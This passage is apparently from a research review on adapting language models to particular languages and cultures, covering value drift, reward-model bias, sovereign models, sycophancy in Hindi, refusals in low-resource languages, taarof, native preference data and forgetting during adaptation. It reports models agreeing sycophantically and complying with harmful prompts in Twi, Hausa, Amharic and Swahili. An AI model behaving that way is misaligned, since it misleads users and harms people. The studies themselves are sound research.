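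*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examines when models acquire their values, using copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models saved throughout training. Each copy answered 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. Llama 3 3B became 38 points more neutral on immigration when trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. The same model became 15 points more supportive of immigration when trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions. Both datasets are meant to teach a model to follow instructions, but 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Many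 of WildChat's neutral answers were refusals by ChatGPT, so a developer who uses such data may teach a model another company's caution as if it were a value.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on 60,908 preference pairs from either UltraFeedback or Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They compared DPO with PPO, the reinforcement learning method behind InstructGPT, and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. They conclude that preference training rarely changed the values set by fine-tuning. With UltraFeedback, their results support this conclusion best for DPO, which moved no position on abortion, immigration or climate action by more than 13 points. PPO raised support for climate action by 20 points and SimPO by 27, and these changes seem too large to call minimal.

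The changes are probably small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same position and differ more in length, tone or style. If both answers support immigration, any reward for supporting it cancels out of r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l), so the pair contains no information about whether support is better. Bhatia and colleagues did not vary the number of pairs, but more pairs of this kind would be unlikely to help much.

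### Reward models inherit values too

In RLHF, majority bias may also come from the existing language model that developers usually use to build the reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten open reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer. Reward models built on Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". When one developer used the same preference data for both, the Llama version still scored forms of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version scored forms of "Love" highest.

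The difference was already present in the pretrained language models. Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data would remove it by training their own reward models, changing only the base model and the data.

| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Did the difference disappear? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | No |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely |
| Qwen and either of the others | About 100,000 | No |
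| Llama and Gemma, trained by another team | Over 630,000 | No |

More data helped, but Llama and Gemma converged only after roughly 100,000 pairs. The last row is harder to interpret because the other team used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its values.

One-word answers are a narrow test, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" is not the same as favouring one population over another. The pairs were also general-purpose, so they probably contained little information about either value. The results still matter for small-sample adaptation, because a few hundred ordinary pairs would leave most of the base model's influence in place. A developer could train reward models from two different base models on the same small dataset and check where they disagree. On those questions, the choice of base model may affect the answer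 more than the group's preferences do. Pretrained models also have dialect gaps, and PRISM preferences were less clearly separated in activations after alignment. Both are further reasons to compare base models before collecting more data.

### Models built for one country

Companies and governments have tried to reduce foreign bias by building models for their own languages. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six models made for India with six global ones, most of them with 7 to 24 billion parameters. The Indian models matched Indian values no better than the global ones did.

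One test used 94 survey questions on which Indian and American opinion differed. For each question, the researchers calculated

lean = similarity to Indian answers − similarity to American answers

They then divided the lean by the size of the difference between the two countries, so −1 means fully American and +1 fully Indian. Unlike the error measure in PLURAL, this score shows the direction of the bias. No model leaned significantly towards India when asked in English without further instructions. Sarvam-M, which had scored well on resisting flattery in several South Asian languages, was at about −0.22, closer to the American end than the global model it was built on.

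One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In India, 53% of respondents called it somewhat or very good, compared with 17% in the United States. Sarvam-M gave a 98% probability to "very bad", which 63% of Americans and 17% of Indians chose. Its answers were therefore far from Indian opinion and much more uniform than American opinion. A developer might reasonably want a model to reject military rule, but such a model would not represent the Indian public on that question.

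Training for India did not reliably add cultural knowledge either. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about customs in each country, before and after adaptation.

| Global model → Indian model | Questions about India | Questions about the US |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
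| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Only Aryabhatta improved on the Indian questions, of which there were just 46. The researchers compared the Indian models with the instruction-tuned versions of the global models, but developers often start from versions without instruction tuning, so some of the decline may come from weaker instruction tuning in the Indian models.

The bias also appeared when people used the models. In one study, 115 Indian participants wrote short essays while Sarvam-M or GPT-4o suggested text. When the topic was a favourite food or public figure, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. It also suggested a barbecue to someone writing about India's Independence Day. Telling the model that the user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but its descriptions stayed generic, such as spices that "tell a story".

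Agarwal and colleagues attribute the results to a shortage of local data. Several of the Indian models were instruction-tuned on machine-translated English datasets, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of native preference data.

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models in six languages, using questions from citizenship tests, school exams and similar sources. Typhoon, a Thai model built on Llama 3 8B, scored 45.8% on the Thai questions, compared with 47.1% for Llama. A Nordic model built on Llama scored 61.4% in Norwegian, compared with 62.4% for Llama. Native speakers also rated answers to questions about local customs. In Thai, Typhoon scored 3.0 out of 5 for fluency and Llama scored 1.0, but for cultural fit Typhoon scored 3.0 and Llama 3.5. With only 15 raters across all six languages,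 small differences in these ratings mean little, but the contrast between fluency and cultural fit matches the Indian results.

Models trained largely on local text from the beginning did better. The 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2 scored 85.3% on the Chinese questions, ahead of GPT-4o at 81.7%, and LG's Exaone was the best of the small models in Korean. This fits the idea that pretraining matters most, but Chae and colleagues mainly tested knowledge, and a model can answer questions about a country's customs correctly without reflecting its values. For example, *The American Ghost in the Machine* placed DeepSeek's models further from China's values than any other model it tested, although a Chinese company developed them.

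Some evidence points in the other direction. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, measured support for values in the German constitution. On one automatic measure, European models scored highest for most of the values, followed by American, then Chinese models. But a language model judge gave nearly all the models high scores, and the researchers say the finding needs further proof. German constitutional values also overlap heavily with those of other Western countries, so this is an easier test than matching opinion in India.

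### Can stronger preferences override earlier values?

Bhatia and colleagues tested whether the small effect of common datasets was due to the data or to preference training itself. They had a Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows how far Llama 3 3B, previously fine-tuned on WildChat, moved towards the position it was trained to prefer.

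| Topic and preferred position | DPO | PPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | +53 points | 0 | +15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +46 | +8 | +2 |
| Abortion, support | +84 | −1 | +43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +90 | +1 | 0 |
| Climate action, support | +44 | +5 | +24 |
| Climate action, oppose | +57 | +4 | +2 |

With DPO, fewer than 10,000 contrasting pairs shifted the model's values, which 60,908 ordinary pairs had failed to do. This is strong evidence against the idea that fine-tuning fixes a model's values permanently. It also helps explain why, in PLURAL, training on 53,988 human-judged pairs for India from Community Alignment reduced the error less than training on 18,096 synthetic pairs. Each synthetic pair contrasts two values, while people comparing ordinary chatbot answers may be choosing the clearer or more detailed one.

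The differences between the training methods are less convincing. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to the KL penalty, but they also used a learning rate 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO. SimPO also moved less than DPO, although it has no reference model to constrain it. In models fine-tuned on Alpaca, however, PPO increased opposition to immigration by 37 points and DPO by 26. That comparison is uncertain because the paper reports identical changes for Llama and Qwen, probably by mistake. They also report that a smaller β kept the DPO model closer to its reference, the opposite of what the exact solution predicts. Anyone adapting a model would do better to try several values of β than to rely on either account.

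The most useful lesson for a small project is to choose pairs whose answers differ in the values that matter to the group. For example, if members prefer advice that gives more weight to family, the two answers should differ in that weight but be equally clear and detailed. A few hundred such pairs might reduce bias more than many thousands of ordinary ones, but none of these studies tested so few. Researchers could repeat Bhatia and colleagues' experiment with 100, 300 and 1,000 pairs judged by members of a real group. Measuring how far the model leans toward the majority's values over the group's, before and after training, would show how much bias each number of pairs removed.

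Strong preference training can also replace one majority's bias with another's. After DPO on the opposing answers, Llama opposed abortion in at least 90% of its answers, which would misrepresent any country where opinion is divided. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in Singapore. Fine-tuning on survey data improved accuracy by an average of 17.4% for subgroups missing from the training data, but it widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served subgroups on measures of how far off each prediction was. Before training, the models were better at imitating people who were young, male, Chinese or Christian. Ethnic Chinese are the majority in Singapore, so a model that moves closer to the national average may still imitate the country's minorities less accurately.

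## Which traits carry over, and which need preferences from the group itself?

A trait tends to carry over if people everywhere would judge it similarly and the model knows the language well. Low toxicity and general helpfulness mostly fit this description. Politeness, some local harms and social values fit it less well, because the group and the majority may prefer different answers. But a group often has to supply something other than preferences, such as more text in its language or questions that outsiders would not think to ask.

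### Sycophancy in Hindi

To separate language from culture, researchers can ask a model the same question in English, in a literal translation, and in a version rewritten the way a local person would put it. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (Sattigeri, February 2026) used this method with 50 prompts per version. In each prompt, a user stated a belief, and the model chose between an answer that agreed and one meant to be more accurate. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model built for coding.

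| Version | Sycophantic choices | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0% | 0% to 0% |
| Hindi, literal translation | 2% | 0% to 6% |
| Hindi, culturally adapted | 16% | 6% to 26% |

The model made no sycophantic choices on the 50 English prompts, one on the literal Hindi translations and eight on the adapted Hindi versions. Adaptation raised the sycophancy rate by 14 points over literal translation, with an interval of 4 to 26, a difference of only seven prompts. The English interval is too narrow, because resampling 50 zeros can only produce zeros. A true rate of up to about 7% would be compatible with that result. Three other models were 12 to 14 points more sycophantic in adapted Hindi than in English, but Sattigeri did not test them on the literal translation, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from language and how much from adaptation.

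The adaptation was also less cultural than the name suggests. The English versions of the published examples are already about India, and the rewriting mostly made the Hindi more formal, for instance by replacing an everyday "I think" with "I believe". At most, the test shows that this model agrees more when the prompt is in formal Hindi, and a formal English version would be needed to check whether the language itself has any effect. Some items are also flawed. In one, the user correctly says that India has 28 states, but agreeing counts as sycophantic.

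The result is still a good reason to test sycophancy with the wording people actually use. The study involved no training, so it doesn't show that training on native preference data would reduce sycophancy.

### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in Urdu

*Pak3H* (Hashmat, Naseem and Raza, August 2026) is a larger test that changes the content of questions as well as their wording. Six Pakistani undergraduates adapted three English datasets in three stages:

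1. They sorted items into those that only needed translating, those that needed Pakistani details, and those that seemed too Western to adapt.
2. They rewrote the second group by hand, for example replacing American driving rules with Pakistani ones. They also tried to rescue the third group and discarded what they could not adapt.
3. A translation model put the items into Urdu, and the annotators corrected the result, checking words against the government's Urdu dictionary.

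Of the 17,846 items kept, 85% needed only translation. GPT-4o mini judged helpfulness by comparing each model's answers with the dataset's reference answers. The table shows win rates in English and Urdu.

| Model | Translated prompts | Gap | Adapted prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 20.1% → 13.5% | 6.7 | 17.3% → 9.8% | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35.2% → 30.1% | 5.1 | 28.5% → 19.4% | 9.1 |
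| Llama 3 70B | 43.4% → 37.5% | 5.9 | 36.2% → 22.1% | 14.1 |

Language explains most of the average loss of helpfulness, although Hashmat and colleagues attribute it mainly to cultural content. Of the helpfulness prompts, 92% were translated without cultural adaptation, and the gap on those is close to the overall gap. The gap was 1 to 8 points wider on the culturally adapted prompts, but there were only 335 of them, and Llama's is the only increase that is probably more than chance.

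Even that increase could come from missing knowledge about Pakistan or from weak Urdu. The English version of an adapted prompt might ask about American law and the Urdu version about Pakistani law, so a model that knew little about Pakistan would do worse on the second question even if it were asked in English. Asking the Pakistani questions in English would separate the two causes. Poor translation also matters. DeepSeek won 34.6% of comparisons in English, 29.3% in human-corrected Urdu and 26.2% in raw machine-translated Urdu, so human correction removed over a third of the loss.

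Honesty fell further, with GPT-4o mini's share of truthful answers dropping from 88% in English to 74% in Urdu. Its combined score, the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, fell from 70.2 to 50.6, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 34.2 to 6.4. The paper sometimes describes these models as answering the questions and sometimes as judging the answers, so some of the drop may come from poor judging in Urdu. Preference data is also unlikely to fix much of the drop if the models don't know the relevant facts.

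The harmlessness result provides little evidence about how models behave. A moderation model classified 74.1% of answers as unsafe in English and 88.7% in Urdu, but these answers were already in the dataset, not new ones from the models under test. Since 84% of them were translated without other changes, they should be about equally harmful in both languages. The moderation model disagreed with human labels on 8% of a sample in English and 12% in Urdu, so its mistakes could explain much or all of the difference.

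### Refusals and local harms

For refusals, language currently seems to be a bigger obstacle than culture, at least in small models. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) wrote literal and localised versions of harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Across models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average probability of a standard refusal phrase was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones.

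The researchers also looked for the refusal signal inside the models. In English, they measured it as r_en, the average activations for harmful prompts minus the average for safe ones. They calculated the same difference, r_t, in each target language, and then the share of the English signal that it retained:

retained share = (r_en · r_t) / (r_en · r_en)

In three models, this was below 10% for every language except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%, and it was negative in several cases. The literal and localised prompts produced nearly identical differences, so rewriting a prompt for local readers changed much less than translating it did.

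Culture may still affect refusals. When a model almost never refuses, localised wording can hardly lower its refusal rate further. The measure also misses refusals in unexpected words or another language. In one Swahili example, Mistral understood a harmful request and complied in coherent Swahili, so poor comprehension doesn't explain every failure to refuse.

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, used a model that could refuse more often. Native speakers of eight languages wrote about 900 harmful prompts per language and labelled each as global or local. People anywhere would recognise a global harm, such as encouraging suicide, while recognising a local one takes some background knowledge. For example, one Filipino prompt asks why the Badjao should not be educated, which is harmful partly because schools have long left out this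 Indigenous group.

Aakanksha and colleagues took 50 global and 50 local prompts per language, had a language model write variations, and used GPT-4 to choose the better of two answers. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Aya model in six of the languages on a mixture containing 15% safety data. The table shows how often GPT-4 rated the model's answers harmful after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The figures before training were calculated from the reported percentage reductions.

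| Harmful prompts used in training | Harmful answers to local prompts | Harmful answers to global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | about 26% | about 36% |
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on global harms removed more than half of the harmful answers to local prompts, so much of this behaviour carries over. Training on local prompts worked better still, even against global harms, but their advantage is plausible but uncertain. Mixing the two hardly beat global prompts alone, though it should have if local prompts were so much more useful. With supervised fine-tuning only, the three training sets differed by less than 2 points. In French, harmful answers to local prompts became more common after training on the mixture.

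This is also evidence for native prompts more than for native preferences, because GPT-4 chose all the preferred answers. Native speakers might have chosen differently. They rated 30.5% of a sample of the trained model's answers as harmful, compared with GPT-4's 14.4%, so GPT-4 missed about half of what they objected to. They still agreed that training had helped, since they had rated 56.7% as harmful beforehand.

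### Politeness

Persian has a system of ritual politeness called taarof. For example, if a taxi driver says the ride is free, the passenger is expected to insist on paying. In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) built 450 scenarios from academic and cultural accounts of taarof, and five native speakers reviewed them. Llama 3 8B's general politeness carried over to these scenarios better than the Persian norm did. A standard classifier rated 84% of its answers as at least somewhat polite, but only 42% followed taarof where it was expected.

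The models had already learned more about taarof than their English answers showed. Translating the scenarios into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 37% to 69%. Adding 12 examples to an English prompt raised Llama's from 37% to 58%. DPO on 532 training examples raised it to 79%, close to native speakers' 82%. Its accuracy also rose from 63% to 70% in scenarios where taarof would be out of place, so it had not simply learned to turn everything down.

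This is one of the best results for small-sample adaptation on a specific custom, though the test had only 105 scenarios, and GPT-4, which wrote some of the training pairs, also judged the answers. The project needed Persian speakers to check the norms, but apparently not to make hundreds of choices between answers.

The language of a prompt also affects the values reflected in a model's answer. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) scored how appropriate models' answers were to Arab culture on 1,623 prompts. When the researchers translated the prompts from Arabic into English or Chinese, all but one model scored lower. Gemini 3.1's score fell from 3.92 in Arabic to 3.26 in English and 3.07 in Chinese. Members of a group who write to a model in the majority's language may therefore get answers that suit them less well, and more training data in the group's own language might not help them.

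### What native preferences add

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of native preference data. Native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese selected or wrote 3,490 questions about customs, opinions, local knowledge and language. They rated about nine answers to each, 31,700 in all, from 1 to 10. The training sets covered 1,513 questions in Chinese, 644 in Arabic and 757 in Japanese, and DPO paired the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each question.

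The table shows scores out of 10 on 150 test questions per language. Each cell gives the score before training, after DPO on the best of up to three general preference datasets, and after DPO on CARE.

| Model | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.33 / 5.77 / 5.85 | 6.49 / 6.38 / 6.90 | 5.09 / 5.06 / 5.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.62 / 4.88 / 5.06 | 7.29 / 7.55 / 7.61 | 3.78 / 3.80 / 3.98 |
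| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.30 / 3.88 / 3.87 | 3.78 / 4.16 / 4.89 | 2.63 / 2.67 / 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.11 / 2.22 / 2.39 | 3.53 / 3.69 / 3.61 | 2.34 / 2.22 / 2.35 |

CARE beat the best general dataset in 10 of 12 cases, and its average lead across all 12 was 0.2 points. The Chinese general datasets had between 1,100 and 2,000 pairs, which contradicts Guo and colleagues' statement that the general datasets were 3 to 17 times larger than CARE. In a separate test, a quarter of CARE's Chinese pairs, or about 380, was enough to improve the models.

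Besides having native judgements, CARE differs from the general datasets in its questions, which are about culture while theirs mostly aren't. A comparison with a method called MAPO comes closer to isolating the effect of the judgements. MAPO used CARE's questions but took its preference signal from the model instead of from people, and it scored lower than DPO with the human ratings in 9 of 12 cases. The human ratings therefore probably helped, although the training method also differed.

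Where the model was weak, most of the gain came from learning about the country and its language rather than from preferences, as the Basque experiments would suggest. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.63 in Japanese, and a version trained further on Japanese text and instructions scored 5.69. Adding CARE's preference data raised that to 6.01, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 at 5.82.

### How to collect native preferences

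The first step is choosing the right prompts, and social norms and everyday customs are good topics to start with. Local people know these customs but rarely write them down. Native speakers said they could answer 87% to 100% of CARE's questions on these topics without looking anything up, while the best pages from a Google search scored only 2.3 to 3.0 out of 10. CARE's contributors found such questions by looking for posts about culture shock.

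The answers also have to differ in ways that matter to the group. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that introduced Community Alignment, asked 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers that expressed different values. In every country, people's preferences varied widely between traditional and secular values and between security and self-expression. Nearly all of the 21 models tested gave secular, self-expressive answers in English, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

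If a developer samples four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expresses traditional values for only 15% of prompts. In a project with 300 prompts, people who prefer such answers could choose one on about 45. Asking the model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%, or about 180 prompts.

To measure the effect on training, the researchers took prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o mark the answer closest to a given value as preferred. Models fine-tuned on ordinary answers, even answers from 21 different models, had win rates near 50% against the original model. With deliberately varied answers, win rates rose to around 70% to 90%. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, so these figures don't measure what people would think of the trained models. But the judge was the same in both conditions, so the obstacle was probably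 that ordinary answers are too similar to each other.

Community Alignment applies this method to people. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and about two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where a country's annotators disagree. Varied answers may not be enough, since PLURAL's synthetic pairs moved a model closer to Indian values than Community Alignment's Indian data did. The group should also help decide which differences to include, because a model asked for "diverse values" may leave out the difference that the group's members care about most.

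The choice of judges also matters. On taarof, native speakers gave the expected answer 82% of the time, but heritage speakers, who have family ties to the language, did so only 60% of the time, so members of a diaspora may be poor substitutes for people who live in the culture. AI judges have similar trouble. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026) compared five leading models with native graders on 103 prompts in Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. The best judge, GPT-5.4, differed from the native graders by 10 percentage points on average, and four of the five models were too lenient. All five did worst where grading relied on unstated local knowledge. But only one person graded each answer, so some of the disagreement may come from the graders' own inconsistency.

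How many people to recruit depends on the subject. CARE used two main annotators each for Chinese and Arabic and five for Japanese. Their agreement with a second set of annotators was 0.84 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect, so a few well-informed people may be enough for questions about customs. But agreement on toxicity was much lower within the demographic groups that Ali and colleagues studied, so two people could not represent a group's views on toxicity.

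### When a group's values conflict with safety norms

PLURAL's adapted models hardly changed on gender egalitarianism, possibly because of their earlier safety training. If a survey finds that most people in a country think men have a stronger right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, a developer adapting a model to that country has to decide whether its advice should reflect this view.

Some would say the model should follow the group. The norms in today's models are not neutral, and *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) notes that work on making models helpful and harmless has often taken a Western perspective. If developers override a group whenever its values differ seriously from their own, adaptation will cover food and manners but little that people care deeply about. Advice that ignores what a user's family and employer believe may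 also be useless.

Others would keep the norm of equal rights, because it is meant to protect people from majorities, including local ones. A national average can hide disagreement between the women and men in the group. A model that endorsed unequal rights would favour one part of the group over another, repeating the problem with pooled preferences on a smaller scale.

Both views allow a model to describe local opinion accurately, or to help a woman talk to relatives who object to her job. They differ on whether it should tell her to give up the job because she is a woman. The case for keeping the norm against such advice seems stronger, because she would be giving up her job for a preference she may not share. But the developer should present this as its own decision and not claim that the model represents the country's views. Preference data can show how many people hold a view, and whether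 men and women differ, but not whether a model should act on it.

Models can also produce a conflict where the local custom has none. In one taarof scenario, GPT-4o declined a woman's offer to share her lunch as inappropriate "given our genders", though the custom being tested was the same for men and women. Asking women in the group to review such answers would help distinguish real local values from a model's stereotypes.

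### The evidence for each trait

The table combines these results with the earlier ones on transfer from English. "Gap" marks a question that remains untested.

| Trait | Evidence that it carries over | Evidence that native data is needed | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Little. Small models repeat themselves or switch language in Twi and Amharic | Native text made the largest difference in Basque. Gap: what native preferences add to it | Good for text, weak for preferences |
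| Helpfulness | English preferences improve general answers in many languages | Models lost more ground in Urdu on prompts with Pakistani content | Good for general requests, weak for local ones |
| Toxicity | English pairs reduced it in all 17 languages tested | Gap: insults specific to a culture | Strong for major languages, none for low-resource ones |
| Refusal | Claude's refusals are similar across seven languages, but small models rarely refuse in four African languages | Localised prompts fared no worse than literal ones, but refusals were too rare for a fair test | Moderate that language is an obstacle. Gap: leading models in low-resource languages |
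| Sycophancy | Mixed, even among major languages | Formal Hindi increased it in one model. Gap: training on native preferences | Weak |
| Local harms | Training on global harms cut harmful answers by 59% | Training on local prompts cut them by 71%. Gap: preferences chosen by native speakers | Moderate, from one model and an AI judge |
| Politeness | General politeness carries over, but taarof mostly does not | 532 examples raised accuracy on taarof from 37% to 79% | Moderate, for one custom |
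| Social and moral values | Poor. Many models lean towards American or secular values | Native ratings helped on cultural questions, and pairs that contrast values can shift a model. Gap: a few hundred native pairs about values | Good that values carry over poorly, weak on how much native data is enough |

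## What is forgotten during adaptation, and how much old data prevents it?

Training a model on a large amount of text in a new language can lower its scores for chatting and following instructions in English by a third. Training on even a few thousand maths problems can undo much of a model's safety training. In several experiments, mixing old data back in, known as replay, prevented most of the loss, often when old data made up 10% of the mixture or less. But in those experiments, replay protected general knowledge or refusals while a model learned maths, code or a language. None of them adapted a model to a minority's preferences, where old data can also bring back the majority bias that adaptation is supposed to remove.

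### How large is the loss?

In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) adapted instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models to Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo, using 200 million tokens of ordinary text per language and no instructions or preference pairs. Updating all the parameters lowered English chat and instruction scores by an average of 34.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 32.3% for the 13-billion-parameter one, across four quite different tests. The smaller model's win rate against GPT-4 on open-ended requests fell from 32.6% to 10.4%, while its accuracy on maths word problems fell from 79.6% to 60.8%.

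Their remedy, source-shielded updates (SSU), freezes the parameters that matter most for English before the new training starts. It runs 500 of the model's original instruction examples through the model and gives each weight the score

s_ij = |θ_ij| · ‖X_j‖

Here θ_ij is the weight connecting input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖ measures how strongly input j was active on those examples. SSU adds up the scores of each input's weights, freezes the weights of the half of the inputs with the highest totals, and trains the rest. The table compares this with freezing the weights of a random half of the inputs. Higher safety scores are better, and all the tests are in English.

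| Training on the new language | Chat and instruction loss, 7B | Chat and instruction loss, 13B | Safety score, 7B | Safety score, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.851 | 0.821 |
| All parameters | 34.1% | 32.3% | 0.797 | 0.737 |
| Half frozen at random | 18.2% | 16.0% | 0.835 | 0.783 |
| Half frozen by SSU | 5.9% | 4.7% | 0.850 | 0.805 |

Freezing parameters at random removes about half of the loss, and choosing the right ones to freeze removes most of the rest. The smaller model still improved in the new languages, where its reading comprehension rose from 33.4% to 40.3% with SSU, compared with 39.3% when all parameters were trained.

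Some of the apparent forgetting came from replying in the wrong language. A model trained with one rival method, which also updated only half the parameters, switched to Igbo partway through an English answer about caring for a wooden table. Across the five languages, 6.4% of that method's answers to English questions mixed languages, compared with 1.0% for SSU.

Small-sample adaptation uses far less data than Yamaguchi and colleagues used for each language. At 300 tokens per answer, 500 preference pairs contain about 300,000 tokens, or 0.15% as many. When they cut the Igbo text to 20 million tokens, updating all the parameters lowered the four chat and instruction scores by an average of about 17%, and the safety score fell only to 0.835. A few hundred pairs may therefore do little damage to general abilities. But training on preference pairs directly changes how a model chooses its answers,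 so it may affect behaviour more than the small number of tokens would suggest.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Changing the training objective is another way to limit the damage. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, blame forgetting on supervised fine-tuning, which penalises a model for any wording that differs from the reference text. Their alternative, published in May 2026, rewards any answer with the right meaning:

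reward = 1.5 · (similarity in meaning to the reference) + 1.0 · (1 if the answer stays in one language, otherwise 0)

A separate model turns the answer and the reference into lists of numbers and measures how close they are. The language check is there because the answering model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese without it.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model either to translate between Tibetan and Chinese or to write Tibetan headlines. For each task, they first trained it to imitate 5,000 examples, then used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy to imitate all the examples. The table shows each model's score on a Chinese reading test, which measures what it retained, and how often GPT-5.2 chose its output on the new task.

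| Task | Training | Chinese reading score | Preferred by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Imitation only | 41.8 | 59.2% |
| Translation | Semantic rewards | 47.0 | 33.5% |
| Headlines | Imitation only | 44.2 | 35.1% |
| Headlines | Semantic rewards | 45.1 | 51.2% |

After translation training, the model trained with semantic rewards was 5 points better at reading Chinese than the model trained by imitation, but it was worse at translating, so it may have forgotten less because it had learned less. Its training was also gentler, with a learning rate 40 times lower and one pass through the data instead of three, which could explain part of the difference. The result for headline writing is more encouraging, since the model trained with semantic rewards wrote better headlines and retained slightly more Chinese.

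"Without alignment tax" overstates the result, because training with semantic rewards still made the model worse at predicting the test's Chinese passages. Its average loss per token rose from 2.61 to 2.85, a smaller rise than with imitation, which raised it to 3.25. Zhang and colleagues don't report the original model's reading score, and they didn't test safety.

### What does a replay ratio mean?

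The replay ratio r is the share of the training mixture that comes from old data. With n pairs from the target group, the number of old pairs needed is

old pairs = n · r/(1 − r)

The factor r/(1 − r) is also the weight that training gives to the old data. The average loss over the mixture is (1 − r) · L_new + r · L_old, and dividing by 1 − r turns this into

L_new + (r/(1 − r)) · L_old

without changing which model is best.

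| Replay ratio r | Old pairs for 500 target pairs | Weight on old data |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 26 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 56 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 500 | 1 |

Papers calculate the percentage of old data from different totals, either the new data alone or the mixture of old and new, so their percentages are not directly comparable. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) sets the old data at 5% of the new data, which is 4.8% of the mixture. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) adds 500 old examples to every 5,000 new ones, which is 10% of the new data but 9.1% of the mixture. The two percentages are close at these levels, but old data equal to 100% of the new data is only 50% of the mixture.

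In *InstructAlign* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2023), r is the number of different old examples available, from none to 100,000, rather than a ratio. The replay ratio, the share of old examples in each batch, was 50% whenever the researchers used replay.

### General knowledge: 1% can be enough

The best evidence for a very low ratio concerns general text. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, trained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on general web text, then fine-tuned them on 12 specialist collections. They varied the amount of specialist text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the share of pretraining text from 0% to 5%. To measure forgetting, they recorded how much worse each model became at predicting general text. This formula fitted their results closely:

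loss after = loss before + A · Dᵇ / ((1 + B · r) · N)ᵃ + E

D is the number of specialist tokens, N is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each collection. B is usually in the hundreds or thousands, so even a tiny r makes a difference. The table uses the published constants to give the middle term as a fraction of its value without replay.

| New text | Remaining at r = 1% | Remaining at r = 5% |
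|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 49% | 24% |
| Scientific papers | 25% | 8% |
| European Parliament proceedings | 11% | 3% |
| Generated maths problems | 4% | 1% |

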